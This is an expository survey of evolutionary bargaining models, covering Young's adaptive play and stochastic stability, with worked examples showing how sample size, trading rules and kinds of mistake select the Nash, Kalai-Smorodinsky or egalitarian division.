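Traders may never reach a convention from a disorderly start if they all see the same evidence. Suppose the record holds only the latest meeting, in which the seller asked 0.7 and the buyer bid 0.3. The seller responds to the bid by asking 0.3, and the buyer responds to the ask by bidding 0.7. At the next meeting they reverse again, and they alternate forever between being too greedy and too generous.

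A record of two meetings, from which each trader draws one, is enough to break the cycle. Suppose the older meeting has the greedy prices and the newer one the generous prices. The seller may draw the older meeting, see a bid of 0.3 and ask 0.3, while the buyer draws the newer one, sees an ask of 0.3 and bids 0.3, so they agree. At the next meeting, the buyer sees an ask of 0.3 whichever record he draws. The seller has an even chance of drawing the newer record and asking 0.3. If she does, 0.3 becomes a convention.

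Young proved that play without mistakes always ends in a convention if the sample is no more than half of the record. The argument for longer records runs like this:

- For n meetings in a row, all the sellers might happen to draw the same n old records, and all the buyers might too. The sellers then all ask the same price, a, and the buyers all bid the same price, b.
- The next seller might draw these n newest meetings. She sees only bids of b, so she asks b. The buyer might still draw the old records and bid b again, and then they trade.
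- As old records drop out, buyers can replace them in the sample with new meetings in which the ask was b. Each replacement makes a bid of b look at least as good as before, so they can go on bidding b until it fills the whole record.

The second step requires the record to hold the n old entries and the n new ones at the same time, so m must be at least 2n. These coincidences are unlikely, but their probability is above zero from any starting point, so they eventually happen. The starting point and luck determine which convention results.

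### How many mistakes it takes to upset a convention

Mistakes make it possible to leave a convention. Suppose the convention gives a side the share x, with utility v(x), and the other side starts to demand δ more by mistake. If a fraction f of the sample shows these mistaken demands, holding out for x gives an average utility of (1 − f) × v(x). Conceding δ gives v(x − δ) for certain. The trader concedes when

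f ≥ [v(x) − v(x − δ)] / v(x).

The right-hand side is the proportion of utility a trader loses by conceding one unit. For a risk-neutral trader it is δ/x, so a trader with a large share gives in sooner, since they lose proportionally less by conceding and more if the deal fails.

Suppose the seller is risk-neutral and the buyer has the square-root utility from earlier sections, with δ = 0.1 and samples of 100. When the price is 0.7, some buyers mistakenly bid 0.6. If a seller finds 14 such bids in her sample, asking 0.7 still earns her 0.602 on average, more than the certain 0.6 from asking 0.6. With 15, the average falls to 0.595, so she asks 0.6. The price can also rise if sellers mistakenly ask 0.8, but a buyer keeps bidding 0.7 until he finds 19 such asks in his sample.

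After the first concession, no further mistakes are necessary. Other sellers may draw the same 15 bids and also ask 0.6. Once buyers can fill their samples with asks of 0.6, they bid 0.6, and the new price spreads through the record. This process also requires those 15 bids to stay available while new meetings accumulate.

The table gives the counts for every price.

| Price | Buyers' mistakes needed to lower it | Sellers' mistakes needed to raise it | Fewest |
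|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | – | 6 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 50 | 7 | 7 |
| 0.3 | 34 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.4 | 25 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 11 | 11 |
| 0.6 | 17 | 14 | 14 |
| 0.7 | 15 | 19 | 15 |
| 0.8 | 13 | 30 | 13 |
| 0.9 | 12 | – | 12 |

Moving the price two steps at once takes more mistakes than moving it one. For example, it takes 29 mistaken bids of 0.5 to bring the price from 0.7 straight down to 0.5.

A very unequal division can also be upset when the side with very little sees some mistakenly generous demands and becomes greedy. *A prospect theory Nash bargaining solution and its stochastic stability* (Sawa, 2021) includes this route in the proof of its general result. At a price of 0.9, a buyer gets only 0.1, and if enough sellers ask 0.1 by mistake, he will gamble on a bid of 0.1. That takes 34 mistakes in this example, far more than the 12 that make a seller concede. When both sides have samples of equal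 size and diminishing marginal utility, this route never takes fewer mistakes than the easier of the two concessions.

### Which convention lasts

The resistance of a move from one convention to another is the smallest number of mistakes that can cause it. If each mistake has probability ε, the probability of a move with a resistance of 15 is roughly proportional to ε¹⁵.

If there were only two conventions, 0.6 and 0.7, moves in each direction would be equally frequent in the long run. The share of time spent at a convention, multiplied by the chance of leaving it, would therefore be the same for both. It takes 15 mistakes to leave 0.7 and 14 to leave 0.6, so the ratio of time at 0.7 to time at 0.6 is proportional to 1/ε. As mistakes become rarer, this ratio grows without limit, and almost all the time is spent at 0.7.

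Dean Foster and Young introduced this idea, called stochastic stability, in 1990. A convention is stochastically stable if the share of time spent there stays above zero as ε shrinks to zero.

With more than two conventions, the flows between them form a network, and comparing pairs is no longer enough. Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, proved a general theorem for this case, adapting a method that Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell had developed for random processes. A tree rooted at a convention has one arrow out of every other convention, and following the arrows from any of them leads to the root. A convention's score is the smallest total resistance of any tree rooted at it, where a tree's total is the sum of the resistances of its arrows. The stochastically stable conventions are those with the lowest score.

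To reach 0.7, prices from 0.1 to 0.6 must rise one step at a time, with resistances of 6, 7, 8, 9, 11 and 14, and prices of 0.9 and 0.8 must fall, with resistances of 12 and 13. The total is 80. If 0.6 is the root, an arrow from 0.7 to 0.6, with resistance 15, replaces the arrow from 0.6 to 0.7, with resistance 14, so the total is 81. If 0.5 is the root, the total is 87, because the price must also fall from 0.6 to 0.5, which takes 17 mistakes instead of the 11 needed to rise from 0.5 to 0.6. The only stochastically stable price is 0.7, which has the lowest total.

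The table shows why the selected convention is the one that takes the most mistakes to upset. As the price rises, it takes fewer mistakes to move sellers and more to move buyers, so the smaller of the two numbers rises to a single peak and then falls. At every other price, the exit that takes the fewest mistakes leads towards the peak, so the tree rooted at the peak uses that exit from each of them. A tree rooted at any other price must include an exit from the peak, which takes the most mistakes, and omits an exit that takes fewer.

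### The Nash solution as the limit

When δ is small, conceding one unit loses a player a proportion of utility of about δ × v′(x)/v(x), where v′ is the rate at which utility rises with money. At the peak, this proportion is about the same on both sides, which is also the condition from Nash's smoothed game. The stable price therefore approaches the Nash solution, which is 2/3 for a risk-neutral seller and a square-root buyer. In the example, 0.7 is the closest price to 2/3 that the money unit allows. With δ = 0.01 and large enough samples, the stable price is 0.67.

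The reasoning behind the condition is different in Young's model, where a trader weighs the loss from giving in against the share of past deals in which holding out would have failed. Risk-averse traders give in after fewer failures, so the price drifts against them over time, even if no one knows who they are.

Trembling-hand perfection also relies on rare mistakes, but it does not eliminate any common price. Young's model can distinguish between these prices because it counts how many mistakes each one withstands.

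### Sample size as bargaining power

Suppose sellers draw n₁ past meetings each and buyers draw n₂, and all are risk-neutral. The number of mistakes that moves a seller is then n₁δ/p, and the number that moves a buyer is n₂δ/(1 − p). These are equal when

p = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂).

Sellers who look at twice as many deals as buyers get 2/3 of the surplus. With other utilities, the stable price approaches a Nash solution weighted by the number of deals each side looks at. Sawa reports a related result by Edoardo Gallo, who put the traders in a network and found that their bargaining power depends on how many connections they have.

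The better-informed side has an advantage because it reacts more slowly to odd demands, not because it predicts the other side better. Its sample is larger, so a given number of odd demands is a smaller proportion of it. Robustness to strategic uncertainty, discussed in the previous section, also gives the larger share to the less uncertain side, but for a different reason.

The foolishly generous demands matter more when buyers and sellers draw samples of different sizes. Suppose δ = 0.1, with sellers sampling 200 meetings and buyers 100. At a price of 0.8, 25 mistaken bids would make a seller concede, but 23 mistaken asks of 0.1 are enough to make a buyer gamble on bidding 0.1. It takes 29 mistakes to dislodge a price of 0.7, more than for any other price, so 0.7 is still the stable one.

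### Mixed populations

Young's paper also covers populations whose members differ in their utilities and sample sizes. The most easily moved members of one side can overturn a convention by themselves, because chance might pick only them for a while, and their concessions then fill the record that everyone else consults. So if some sellers sample 100 meetings and others 400, while all buyers sample 50, the sellers' sample size counts as 100, and the price with risk-neutral traders is 100/150, or 2/3. Similarly, if half the buyers in the earlier example were risk-neutral, the result would still be near 2/3, because the buyers with square-root utility are easier to move.

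This result depends heavily on mistakes being vanishingly rare. In that limit, only the number of mistakes needed to shift the precedent matters, not how often the easily moved traders turn up, so one nervous buyer in a million would lower every buyer's share. With a realistic rate of mistakes, a group that small should have little effect.

If the same people sometimes buy and sometimes sell, the price goes to an even split. The most easily moved seller is then the same kind of person as the most easily moved buyer, so the two counts are symmetric and equal at 0.5. If the earlier example has square-root traders on both sides, it takes 11 mistakes to upset a price of 0.5 but only 9 to upset a price of 0.6, because a square-root seller gives in sooner than a risk-neutral one. A price of 0.4 also takes 9.

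This is a better argument for an even split than the appeals to symmetry in earlier sections. Nobody in the model cares about fairness, and the two people at a given meeting may have very different attitudes to risk. The argument requires only that some people switch between the two roles. Traders in second-hand lamps might do so, since they both buy and sell, but landlords and tenants usually wouldn't.

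### Outside options and more than two parties

In the models described so far, traders who fail to agree get nothing. Sawa lets each trader take a sure sum at the start instead of bargaining. Traders who care only about their average money gain split the surplus evenly in the long run, unless one side's sure sum is more than half the surplus. That side then gets about its sure sum, and the other side gets the rest.

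Sawa then assumes that people compare what they get with the sure sum they gave up, and dislike a loss more than they like an equal gain. This makes people fight hard to stay above the sure sum when their share is close to it, but it also makes them fear ending up with nothing, so they concede sooner. Suppose utility is the square root of a gain, losses count 1.2 times as much, and only the seller has a sure sum. If the sum is 0.7, she ends up with about 0.74. If it is 0.1, she ends up with about 0.44, less than the buyer. With the values that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated from experiments, almost any sure sum below half the surplus reduces the share of the person who has it.

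According to Sawa, experiments on bargaining with a sure alternative have mostly supported the simpler result. But they were designed to compare it with a rule that first gives each side its sure sum and then splits what remains, not to measure the effect of loss aversion.

Agastya extends the model to several parties who produce something together, such as the owners of land, labour and machinery. Each demands a payment, and smaller groups can also produce something by themselves. If each party adds more to a larger group than to a smaller one, the conventions are exactly the core, the set of divisions that no smaller group could improve on by working alone. As the money unit shrinks, the stable divisions among these approach the one with the largest product of utilities. To keep the proof manageable, Agastya lets players make only small mistakes.

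### Waiting times

A long-run prediction may be useless if the market takes too long to reach it. Suppose the price in the worked example is 0.7, the record holds 200 meetings, and 1% of bids are mistakes. The price cannot fall until at least 15 of the bids in the record are mistakes. Even counting mistakes of every size, the chance that the record contains that many at any given moment is about 1 in 400 million. For its first few centuries, such a market would most likely stay at whichever convention it reached first.

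The wait is shorter if mistakes are more common. If a tenth of the bids were mistakes, the record would hold 20 of them on average, and conventions would break down much more often. But the theorem concerns the limit as the mistake rate goes to zero. When mistakes are common, the price may spend much of its time away from the stable convention.

Going directly from a price of 0.1 to 0.7 would take 43 mistakes by sellers within one buyer's sample, but if the price moves one step at a time, no step takes more than 14. The time needed therefore depends mostly on the last step, which is the hardest. A low price is also much easier to upset than a price near the peak, so very unequal conventions should disappear long before moderately unequal ones. A smaller money unit makes each step easier but adds more steps.

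People may also learn from only a few neighbours instead of from the whole market. In many coordination games, a new convention can then take over a small group quickly and spread from there, and the waiting time no longer grows with the population. Arieli and Young note in *Stochastic learning dynamics and speed of convergence in population games* that most such results concern games with only two choices for each player, so they do not automatically apply to bargaining over many prices. Arieli and Young study games in which anyone may meet anyone. There, the wait can grow exponentially with the population if people depart from best reply independently, but it is far shorter if some shocks affect many people at once. For instance, news of a shortage might lead many sellers to ask too much in the same week. Young's model leaves out such shared shocks, which occur in real markets.

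Sawa recommends comparing the model with the slow development of social customs, and doubts that it describes how quickly individuals learn in a laboratory. Customary shares between landlords and tenants are a better test than an hour of bargaining between students.

### The money unit and the size of the sample

The selection also depends on how δ compares with the sample size. In the worked example, δ was 0.1 and the samples held 100 meetings. If we keep the sample size and reduce δ to 0.01, a convention at any price from 0.50 to 0.99 takes exactly 2 mistakes to overturn, because the number of mistakes must be whole. From 0.50 to 0.75, 2 mistakes can also move the price one step in either direction, except that a rise from 0.75 takes 3. All 26 prices in this range are stochastically stable, so the model no longer selects a single price.

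With δ = 0.001, a single mistake can move the price up or down from any point between 0.10 and 0.94. If only the money unit shrinks, the mechanism therefore no longer selects a price, so approaching the Nash solution requires larger samples as well as a smaller unit.

Young's result avoids this by requiring a convention to be stable for all large enough samples. With δ = 0.01, samples of about 9,100 are enough to guarantee that 0.67 takes more mistakes to upset than 0.66. The record must then hold at least 18,200 meetings, and upsetting the stable convention takes about 136 mistakes within one sample, so the waiting time is enormous. In practice, a range of prices would be about equally durable among traders who consult a modest number of past deals and bargain in small units.

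The result also takes its limits in a fixed order, first letting mistakes disappear for a given money unit and then shrinking the unit. Sawa is unsure whether the selected price would be the same if traders could name any number. Work on other games has taken these limits in the opposite order, but Sawa leaves that case open for bargaining.

The money unit is less of a problem for real prices, since traders do use round numbers. If everyone in a market names prices in whole hundreds of dollars, δ is large and there are few conventions, so modest samples are enough to distinguish between them. But the stable price is then only the round number nearest the Nash solution, and the explanation depends partly on the traders' habit of rounding.

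### Traders who look ahead

The traders in Young's model are myopic. They assume that the other side will keep behaving as it has, and they never ask why the record looks as it does. A more thoughtful seller could try to predict what the buyer will conclude from his own sample and respond to that prediction.

Sáez-Martí and Weibull (1999), in *Clever Agents in Young's Evolutionary Bargaining Model*, add clever traders to one population. A clever seller knows the buyers' utility, samples past asks instead of past bids, works out a buyer's reply to them, and names her best reply to that. Clever traders sometimes gain from this, but if both sides have equal information, the Nash solution is still the long-run outcome.

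Suppose sellers sample 50 past meetings, buyers sample 100, and all are risk-neutral. In Young's model, the sellers get 1/3 of the surplus. If some sellers are clever and a few sellers ask too much by mistake, a clever seller may see enough of these asks in her sample of 50 to expect buyers to concede, even though buyers, with samples of 100, would need to see twice as many. She raises her ask on purpose, others do the same, and the buyers eventually concede. The buyers lose the advantage of their larger sample, and the surplus comes to be split evenly. If both sides had sampled 100 meetings, a clever seller would have needed to see as many mistaken asks as a buyer does, and the clever sellers would not have changed the split.

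If only some sellers are clever, the buyers' mistakes can still lower the price, because the ordinary sellers respond to them. Similarly, Matros finds in *Clever agents in adaptive learning* that, in all finite two-player games, Young's method selects the same group of strategies with clever agents as without them, provided that not everyone is clever.

Clever traders still look only one step ahead. Someone who expected to sell for years might deliberately ask too much, losing some sales now to change the record. In a large population this is hardly worthwhile, because the seller bears the whole loss from her failed sales, while all sellers share the benefit of a higher price and she takes part in few of the later meetings. The one-step assumption is harder to defend for a union or a large firm, which takes part in many deals and keeps much of the benefit.

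Other traders might respond to the person in front of them and ignore the record. Dawid and Dermietzel (2004), in *How Robust is the Equal Split Norm?*, simulated 100 agents who copied whichever strategies had earned the most, with a 1% chance of a random change. When every agent committed to a fixed demand, an even split quickly took over and lasted. When agents could also use a responsive strategy, which recognises the other side's commitment and accepts whatever it leaves, the simulations had repeated periods of disagreement and unequal demands.

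Their payoffs may explain this. Responsive agents and agents who always demand half earn the same when they meet each other, so chance can change their proportions. Once more than half the population is responsive, an agent who demands everything earns more than one who demands half, and greedy agents spread until they start to meet each other. These agents imitate success instead of replying to precedent, so the simulations don't contradict Young's theorem, but they show that an even split can be fragile when some agents give way to anyone committed enough.

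Dawid and Dermietzel also note that the Nash solution is not selected in most models where traders can first make an investment that increases the surplus but that no contract covers. The traders then begin bargaining after spending different amounts.

Changing the rule for mistakes, or the rule that sets the price when a bid exceeds an ask, changes the resistances and can therefore change the price that the model selects. Young's traders err by picking any price at random, but in the experiment in *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice*, people's departures from best reply were intentional and depended on what was at stake. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) similarly concludes that the way learning algorithms explore in repeated interactions determines which equilibrium lasts.

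## How the selected price depends on trading rules and kinds of mistake

Young's result concerns the demand game, in which any money left between the bid and the ask is lost. In the price-naming game the traders share that money, and k sets the shares. The value of k has no effect on which prices are equilibria, but Agastya showed that it determines which one lasts in the long run. A rule that seems to favor sellers leaves them with a lower price. Other economists kept the trading rule but changed the kinds of mistake traders make, and some of their models select still other prices.

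### Two prices

Suppose both traders are risk-neutral and the only possible prices are 0.2 and 0.6. In a game with two choices, the risk-dominant convention is the one that lasts in Young's model, so we only need to compare what each side loses by switching alone.

- At 0.6, a seller who asks 0.2 still sells, at a price of 0.2 + 0.4k, and loses 0.4(1 − k). A buyer who bids 0.2 loses a purchase worth 0.4 to him. The product is 0.16(1 − k).
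- At 0.2, a buyer who bids 0.6 pays 0.4k more than before. A seller who asks 0.6 loses a sale worth 0.2 to her. The product is 0.08k.

The lower price wins when 0.08k is more than 0.16(1 − k), which means when k is above 2/3. For any two prices p and P, with p the lower, the same comparison gives the condition

k × p > (1 − k) × (1 − P).

The next table gives the number of mistakes that upset each convention when traders look at samples of 100 past meetings.

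| k | Mistakes needed to leave 0.6 | Mistakes needed to leave 0.2 | Price that lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 62 | 17 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 34 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 29 | 45 | 0.2 |

When k is 0.8, a seller who lowers her ask from 0.6 to 0.2 while most buyers still bid 0.6 gets 0.52 from those buyers, only 0.08 less than before. A buyer who raises his bid from 0.2 to 0.6 while most sellers still ask 0.2 pays those sellers 0.52, which is 0.32 more than before, so conceding is much more expensive for him.

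### Many prices

Comparing prices in pairs is not enough when there are more than two, so Agastya defines the risk potential of a price. The risk potential of p is how confident a trader must be that the other side will name p before naming p is sure to be the best reply, whatever else the other side might name. Traders stick to a price with a low risk potential even when they have considerable doubts that the other side will name it.

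For a price in the middle of the range, the doubt that matters most is that the other side has become slightly greedier. Let δ be the money unit. A risk-neutral seller gives way when the share of bids at p − δ reaches

(1 − k)δ / (p − kδ),

and a buyer gives way when the share of asks at p + δ reaches

kδ / (1 − p − (1 − k)δ).

The risk potential is 1 minus the smaller of the two shares. As the price rises, the first share falls and the second grows, so the smaller share is largest, and the risk potential lowest, where the two are equal. For small δ, they are equal when (1 − k)/p = k/(1 − p), which gives p = 1 − k.

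With k = 0.8, δ = 0.1 and samples of 100, a seller at a price of 0.5 lowers his ask after seeing 5 low bids, while a buyer raises his bid only after seeing 17 high asks, so the price tends to fall. At 0.2, a seller lowers his ask after 17 low bids and a buyer raises his bid after 11 high asks, so it takes at least 11 mistakes to move the price. Every other price can be moved by 10 or fewer, so 0.2 is the long-run price.

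Agastya's general theorem covers risk-averse traders. As the money unit shrinks, the price with the lowest risk potential approaches the one that maximises

(buyer's utility gain)^k × (seller's utility gain)^(1 − k).

This is a weighted Nash solution in which the seller's weight is 1 − k. If the seller's utility is p^α and the buyer's is (1 − p)^α, the price is 1 − k for any α. With a risk-neutral seller and the square-root buyer from earlier sections, the price is 2/3 when k = 1/2, as in Young's model, and 1/3 when k = 0.8.

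A second theorem shows that the price with the lowest risk potential is also the stochastically stable one if enough pairs meet in each period. Agastya doubts that this holds far beyond the double auction, because Toshimasa Maruta constructed a game with four choices in which the two differ.

The market in Agastya's proof differs a little from Young's. Many pairs meet in each period, and traders respond to the previous period's prices. Pairs that trade leave, and identical newcomers replace them. Traders who fail to trade stay and sometimes repeat their last price, so mistakes can build up over several periods. For example, a buyer who bids too low and fails to get the lamp may bid low again in the same period that another buyer first makes that mistake.

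The same proof shows how long the market takes to reach the stable price. If m pairs meet in each period, both sides have the utility exponent α, and the money unit is δ, the hardest step takes a run of about αδm mistakes. With 1,000 pairs and a money unit of 0.01, that is about 10 mistakes for traders who are nearly risk-neutral and 5 for traders with square-root utility. More risk-averse traders concede sooner, so their market reaches the stable price faster. The value of k determines the stable price but does not affect the number of mistakes needed.

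### Why a rule that favours sellers lowers their price

A seller who will meet a stranger only once should want a high k, because it gives her more of the difference whenever the bid exceeds the ask.

In a market with a convention, the bid equals the ask and there is no difference to share, so k instead determines how much it costs each side to concede. When k is 0.8, a small concession costs a seller a quarter of what it costs a buyer. If some buyers start to bid low, many sellers accept the lower price because conceding costs them little, whereas buyers have good reason to refuse if some sellers start to ask for more. A high k protects each seller when she lowers her ask, but it also weakens her bargaining position because other sellers concede more readily too.

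In the extreme case where k is 1, the ask doesn't affect the price, so a seller has no reason to ask for more than her own valuation, and a buyer who knows this bids almost nothing.

Agastya notes that Williams observed the same inverse relationship in 1987 among traders with private valuations, in a model without learning. Suppose again that both valuations are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. When k = 1, each seller asks exactly what the lamp is worth to her, and each buyer bids half of what it is worth to him. The buyer gains 0.083 on average and the seller 0.042. When k = 0, the buyer gains 0.042 on average and the seller 0.083.

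The long-run argument has a practical limit. Suppose the price in a market of 1,000 pairs is 0.50, the money unit is 0.01, and the organiser raises k from 0.5 to 0.8. The price stays at 0.50 at first, since that is still a strict equilibrium, and sellers gain a little from each accidental overbid. But it now takes only 5 low bids in one period, instead of 11, to persuade sellers to ask 0.49. The price will drift down at a speed that depends on how often buyers bid low by mistake. A seller who plans to leave the market soon could sensibly vote for the higher k.

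Some rule changes don't affect the selected price. Suppose that when the bid covers the ask, the trade happens at the bid with probability 0.3, at the ask with probability 0.2, and not at all with probability 0.5. The chance of no trade halves every expected gain, which doesn't change anyone's preferences. The game is therefore equivalent to one with k = 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, and two traders with the same attitude to risk end up at a price of 0.4.

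The trading rule can also offset an advantage in information. Sellers who look at twice as many past deals as buyers are twice as hard to move, but when k = 2/3, conceding costs them half as much as it costs buyers. The two effects cancel, so the selected price is 0.5.

### Capturing what the other side leaves unclaimed

In a 1994 paper, Agastya had already found the same pattern in the demand game. Each side gets its demand plus a fixed fraction of whatever the two demands leave unclaimed, and the two fractions need not add up to 1. Agastya interprets the fraction as perseverance, since a persevering bargainer gets more of what is left.

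In the long run, persevering bargainers do worse. If the first side captures a fraction s of any unclaimed money and the second captures a fraction t, the stable division approaches the Nash solution with weights 1 − s and 1 − t. Two risk-neutral sides with equal samples therefore divide the surplus in the ratio of 1 − s to 1 − t. For example, if s = 1/2 and t = 0, the first side gets 1/3 of the surplus.

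Suppose the first side receives any money that neither side demands. A player on that side who sees one greedy demand by the other side in the record may as well concede, because in all the other meetings the player gets the conceded money back as part of the leftover. One mistake is therefore enough to shift the division against the first side, while a shift in its favor takes a series of mistakes.

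This model includes several of the earlier games as special cases. When both fractions are 0, it is Young's demand game. When the fractions are k for the seller and 1 − k for the buyer, the weights become 1 − k and k, as in the price-naming game. Only the ratio of the weights matters, so two sides that each capture 40% of the unclaimed money still divide the surplus equally, even though the other 20% is lost.

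The same comparison works when money is shared in proportion to demands, although this rule does not fit the model exactly because the fraction changes with the price. The side with the larger share loses less by conceding under this rule, which moves the price towards the middle. For the risk-neutral seller and the square-root buyer, the two sides are equally easy to move at a price of 0.586, compared with 0.667 when unclaimed money is lost.

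### When both sides must name the same contract

In the contract game, the two sides get something only if they name exactly the same division. An ask of 0.5 and a bid of 0.7 produce no sale, although each trader would have accepted the other's price, so conceding is as risky as holding out. A seller will lower her ask to match low bids only when about half of the bids in her sample are low, so small concessions no longer move the price easily.

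When a bid and an ask must match for trade to occur, the easiest way to upset an established price is to tempt one side with a much better one. Suppose the price is 0.7 and some sellers ask almost nothing by mistake. A buyer who matches them gains nearly 1 from each of those sellers, while a buyer who stays at 0.7 gains 0.3 from each of the others. The buyer switches once the mistaken asks reach 0.3/1.3, or 23% of the total. A seller would leave the same price only if at least 41% of buyers bid almost 1. At 0.5, both figures are 33%, which makes it the hardest price to upset.

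When a mistake is equally likely to be any contract, the convention that lasts is the one that gives each side the same fraction of the best gain it could have. This is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, and Young proved the result in 1998.

*Equilibrium selection in bargaining models* (Binmore, Samuelson and Young, 2003) gives simple sufficient conditions for finding the stable convention, which differ between two kinds of adjustment. In random best-response dynamics, who revises their choice at any moment is random. In continuous best-response dynamics, the population moves smoothly towards its current best replies. With equally likely mistakes, the paper finds the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution in the contract game and the Nash solution in the demand game.

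### Mistakes in one's own favour

The Kalai-Smorodinsky result has an odd explanation, in which the price falls from 0.7 because sellers, who are doing well, start to give the lamp away. Naidu, Hwang and Bowles (2010), in *Evolutionary bargaining with intentional idiosyncratic play*, argue that real conventions change because people push for terms that favor them. Workers strike for union recognition, employers lock out workers who ask for too much, and tenants hold out for a larger share of the crop. In the paper's model, people who depart from best reply ask only for a contract that would be better for them if everyone adopted it.

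Their example has three contracts between two sides, which we can call landlords and tenants. The contracts give landlords and tenants payoffs of 5 and 60, 12 and 20, or 36 and 1. The second is the Kalai-Smorodinsky contract because it gives each side a third of its best possible payoff. The first is the Nash contract because it has the largest product of payoffs, 300. The table shows what share of one side must depart from the convention before the other side responds.

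| Landlord's and tenant's payoffs | Nash product | Easiest exit, any mistake possible | Easiest exit, only self-serving mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 60 | 300 | 12% | 75% |
| 12, 20 | 240 | 25% | 71% |
| 36, 1 | 36 | 1.6% | 75% |

When any mistake is possible, the middle contract is the hardest to leave, so it lasts. The third contract, for example, is easier to leave because tenants get only 1 under it and will switch as soon as 1 in 61 landlords offers them 60.

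When mistakes are self-serving, the first and third contracts are equally hard to leave, but the middle contract is easier to leave for the first than for the third. Landlords give it up for the first when 71% of tenants insist on the first, while tenants give it up for the third only when 95% of landlords insist on the third. Naidu and colleagues' proof uses a shortcut for such cases, in which an arrow marks the easiest exit from each convention. If the arrows lead to a single pair of conventions that point at each other, and no other convention is harder to leave than both of them, the one in the pair that is harder to leave is stable. Here the first and middle contracts point at each other, with exits at 75% and 71%, so the first is stable. When any mistake is possible, the shortcut gives no answer and the full comparison of trees is necessary, because the first and third contracts then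 point at each other but the middle one is harder to leave than either.

They prove that self-serving mistakes select the Nash solution in the contract game in general, when the two populations are of equal size and the money unit is small. With such mistakes, a convention changes only when one side concedes, which requires slightly more than half of the other side to make mistakes. The excess over half depends on the proportion of its utility that the conceding side loses by giving up one unit. The same quantity leads to the Nash solution in Young's model.

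The smaller of the two groups also does better, because a given share of a small group is more likely to depart from the convention at the same time by chance. In the demand game, 50 landlords facing 100 tenants, all risk-neutral, would end up with 2/3 of the surplus.

### Costly mistakes are rarer

So far, every possible mistake has been equally likely, however much utility it loses. Under the logit rule, used earlier to model noisy demands, a choice becomes exponentially rarer as the utility it gives up grows. As the noise shrinks, the difficulty of leaving a convention becomes the number of mistakes multiplied by the utility each one loses, rather than the number alone. *A classification of bargaining solutions by evolutionary origin* accordingly identifies two factors that drive selection, which are how easily people make errors and how easily others respond to them. In the price-naming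 game, k affected selection only through the responses.

*Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice* solves the contract game under this rule. Suppose first that mistakes are self-serving. With a fine money unit, about half of one side must make mistakes before the other side switches. The number of mistakes needed is therefore the same in both directions, and only the loss from each mistake matters. A seller who holds out for more at a price of 0.3 loses a sale worth 0.3, and a buyer who holds out for less at 0.7 also loses 0.3. At 0.5, anyone who holds out loses 0.5. The convention that lasts is therefore the one that gives the worse-off side as much as possible, which is the egalitarian solution, where both sides have equal utility gains.

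If people can make any kind of mistake, the result is a new division, which the paper calls the Logit bargaining solution. Strangely, a trader can end up worse off under it when money becomes worth more to her. Suppose two risk-neutral traders split the surplus equally, and then every amount of money becomes worth 10% more to the seller. Her share falls to 43%, and even her utility falls, from 0.5 to 0.47. This is because her best possible payoff is now higher, so a few mistakenly generous buyers are more tempting to sellers, which makes the conventions that favour sellers easier to upset.

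Unlike the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, both divisions depend on the units of utility. The choice of unit is usually arbitrary, but it has a meaning under the logit rule. Doubling a buyer's utilities while leaving the noise unchanged makes him less likely to make mistakes that would lose him a lot. He therefore holds out less often, and since the side that holds out more often tends to gain, he tends to pay a higher price.

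Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2018), in *Positive feedback in coordination games*, solve the demand game under the same rule, which is harder because compatible demands now pay something even when they don't match. They prove that the cheapest way out of a convention always consists of the same mistake repeated, when the population is large. If any mistake is possible, the long-run division is again the Nash solution. If mistakes are self-serving, it is a division between the Nash and egalitarian solutions. With s for the seller's utility and f(s) for the buyer's, it satisfies

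(f(s)/s)² = −f′(s),

where the Nash solution has f(s)/s without the square.

Self-serving mistakes give a more equal result here because they remove one route to the Nash solution. When the Nash solution favours sellers, the last steps up to it come from buyers who bid slightly too much. Nearly all the buyers must overbid, but each loses very little, so this route is the easiest under the logit rule. If buyers never err in the sellers' favour, the price stops below the Nash solution.

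### The results side by side

The table gives the results for a risk-neutral seller and a buyer with square-root utility. In the last column the buyer's utility is doubled, which changes the result only under the logit rule.

| Game | Mistakes | Long-run division | Price | Price with buyer's utility doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-naming, k = 0.5 | Any, equally likely | Nash | 0.667 | 0.667 |
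| Price-naming, k = 0.8 | Any, equally likely | Nash, with weight 0.2 on the seller | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Demand game | Any, equally likely | Nash | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Demand game | Self-serving, equally likely | Nash | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Demand game | Any, logit | Nash | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Demand game | Self-serving, logit | Hwang and Rey-Bellet's | 0.647 | 0.736 |
| Contract game | Any, equally likely | Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.618 | 0.618 |
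| Contract game | Self-serving, equally likely | Nash | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Contract game | Any, logit | Logit bargaining solution | 0.618 | 0.750 |
| Contract game | Self-serving, logit | Egalitarian | 0.618 | 0.828 |

The logit rows omit the price-naming game because Hwang and Rey-Bellet's theorem does not cover it. A bid above the ask raises the seller's price, which breaks one of the theorem's conditions. A rough calculation with the same weighting, for two risk-neutral traders who make self-serving mistakes, gives p/(1 − p) = √((1 − k)/k). With k = 0.8, the price is 1/3 instead of 0.2. Sellers still do worse under a high k, but the effect is weaker because buyers lose more by holding out when the price is low, so they do it less often.

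### What people's mistakes look like

The contract-game paper also reports an experiment on which kind of mistake people make, with 100 participants in Hong Kong. Each of the five sessions had two groups of 10 and ran for 200 periods. In every period, each member of one group met a member of the other, and both chose among five contracts. Participants saw what the other group had chosen in the previous period but not what it had earned, so they could not aim for a division that seemed fair.

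More than 90% of choices were best replies, and every session settled on a convention. Of the 1,012 departures from best reply, 844 could be read as intentional, because the person asked for a better contract than the best reply would have given. If people had chosen at random among the other contracts, between 25% and 75% of departures would have looked intentional, depending on the best reply. The actual share was clearly higher than chance in four of the six combinations of group and best reply with enough data. In the other two, people already had a fairly good contract and seldom departed from it.

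People also departed from their best reply more often when they had less to lose. In each group, the rate was 11% for those whose best reply paid poorly and 2% or 3% for those whose best reply paid well. This is evidence against the assumption that all mistakes are equally likely, and the paper concludes that the egalitarian solution is the most plausible long-run norm of the four.

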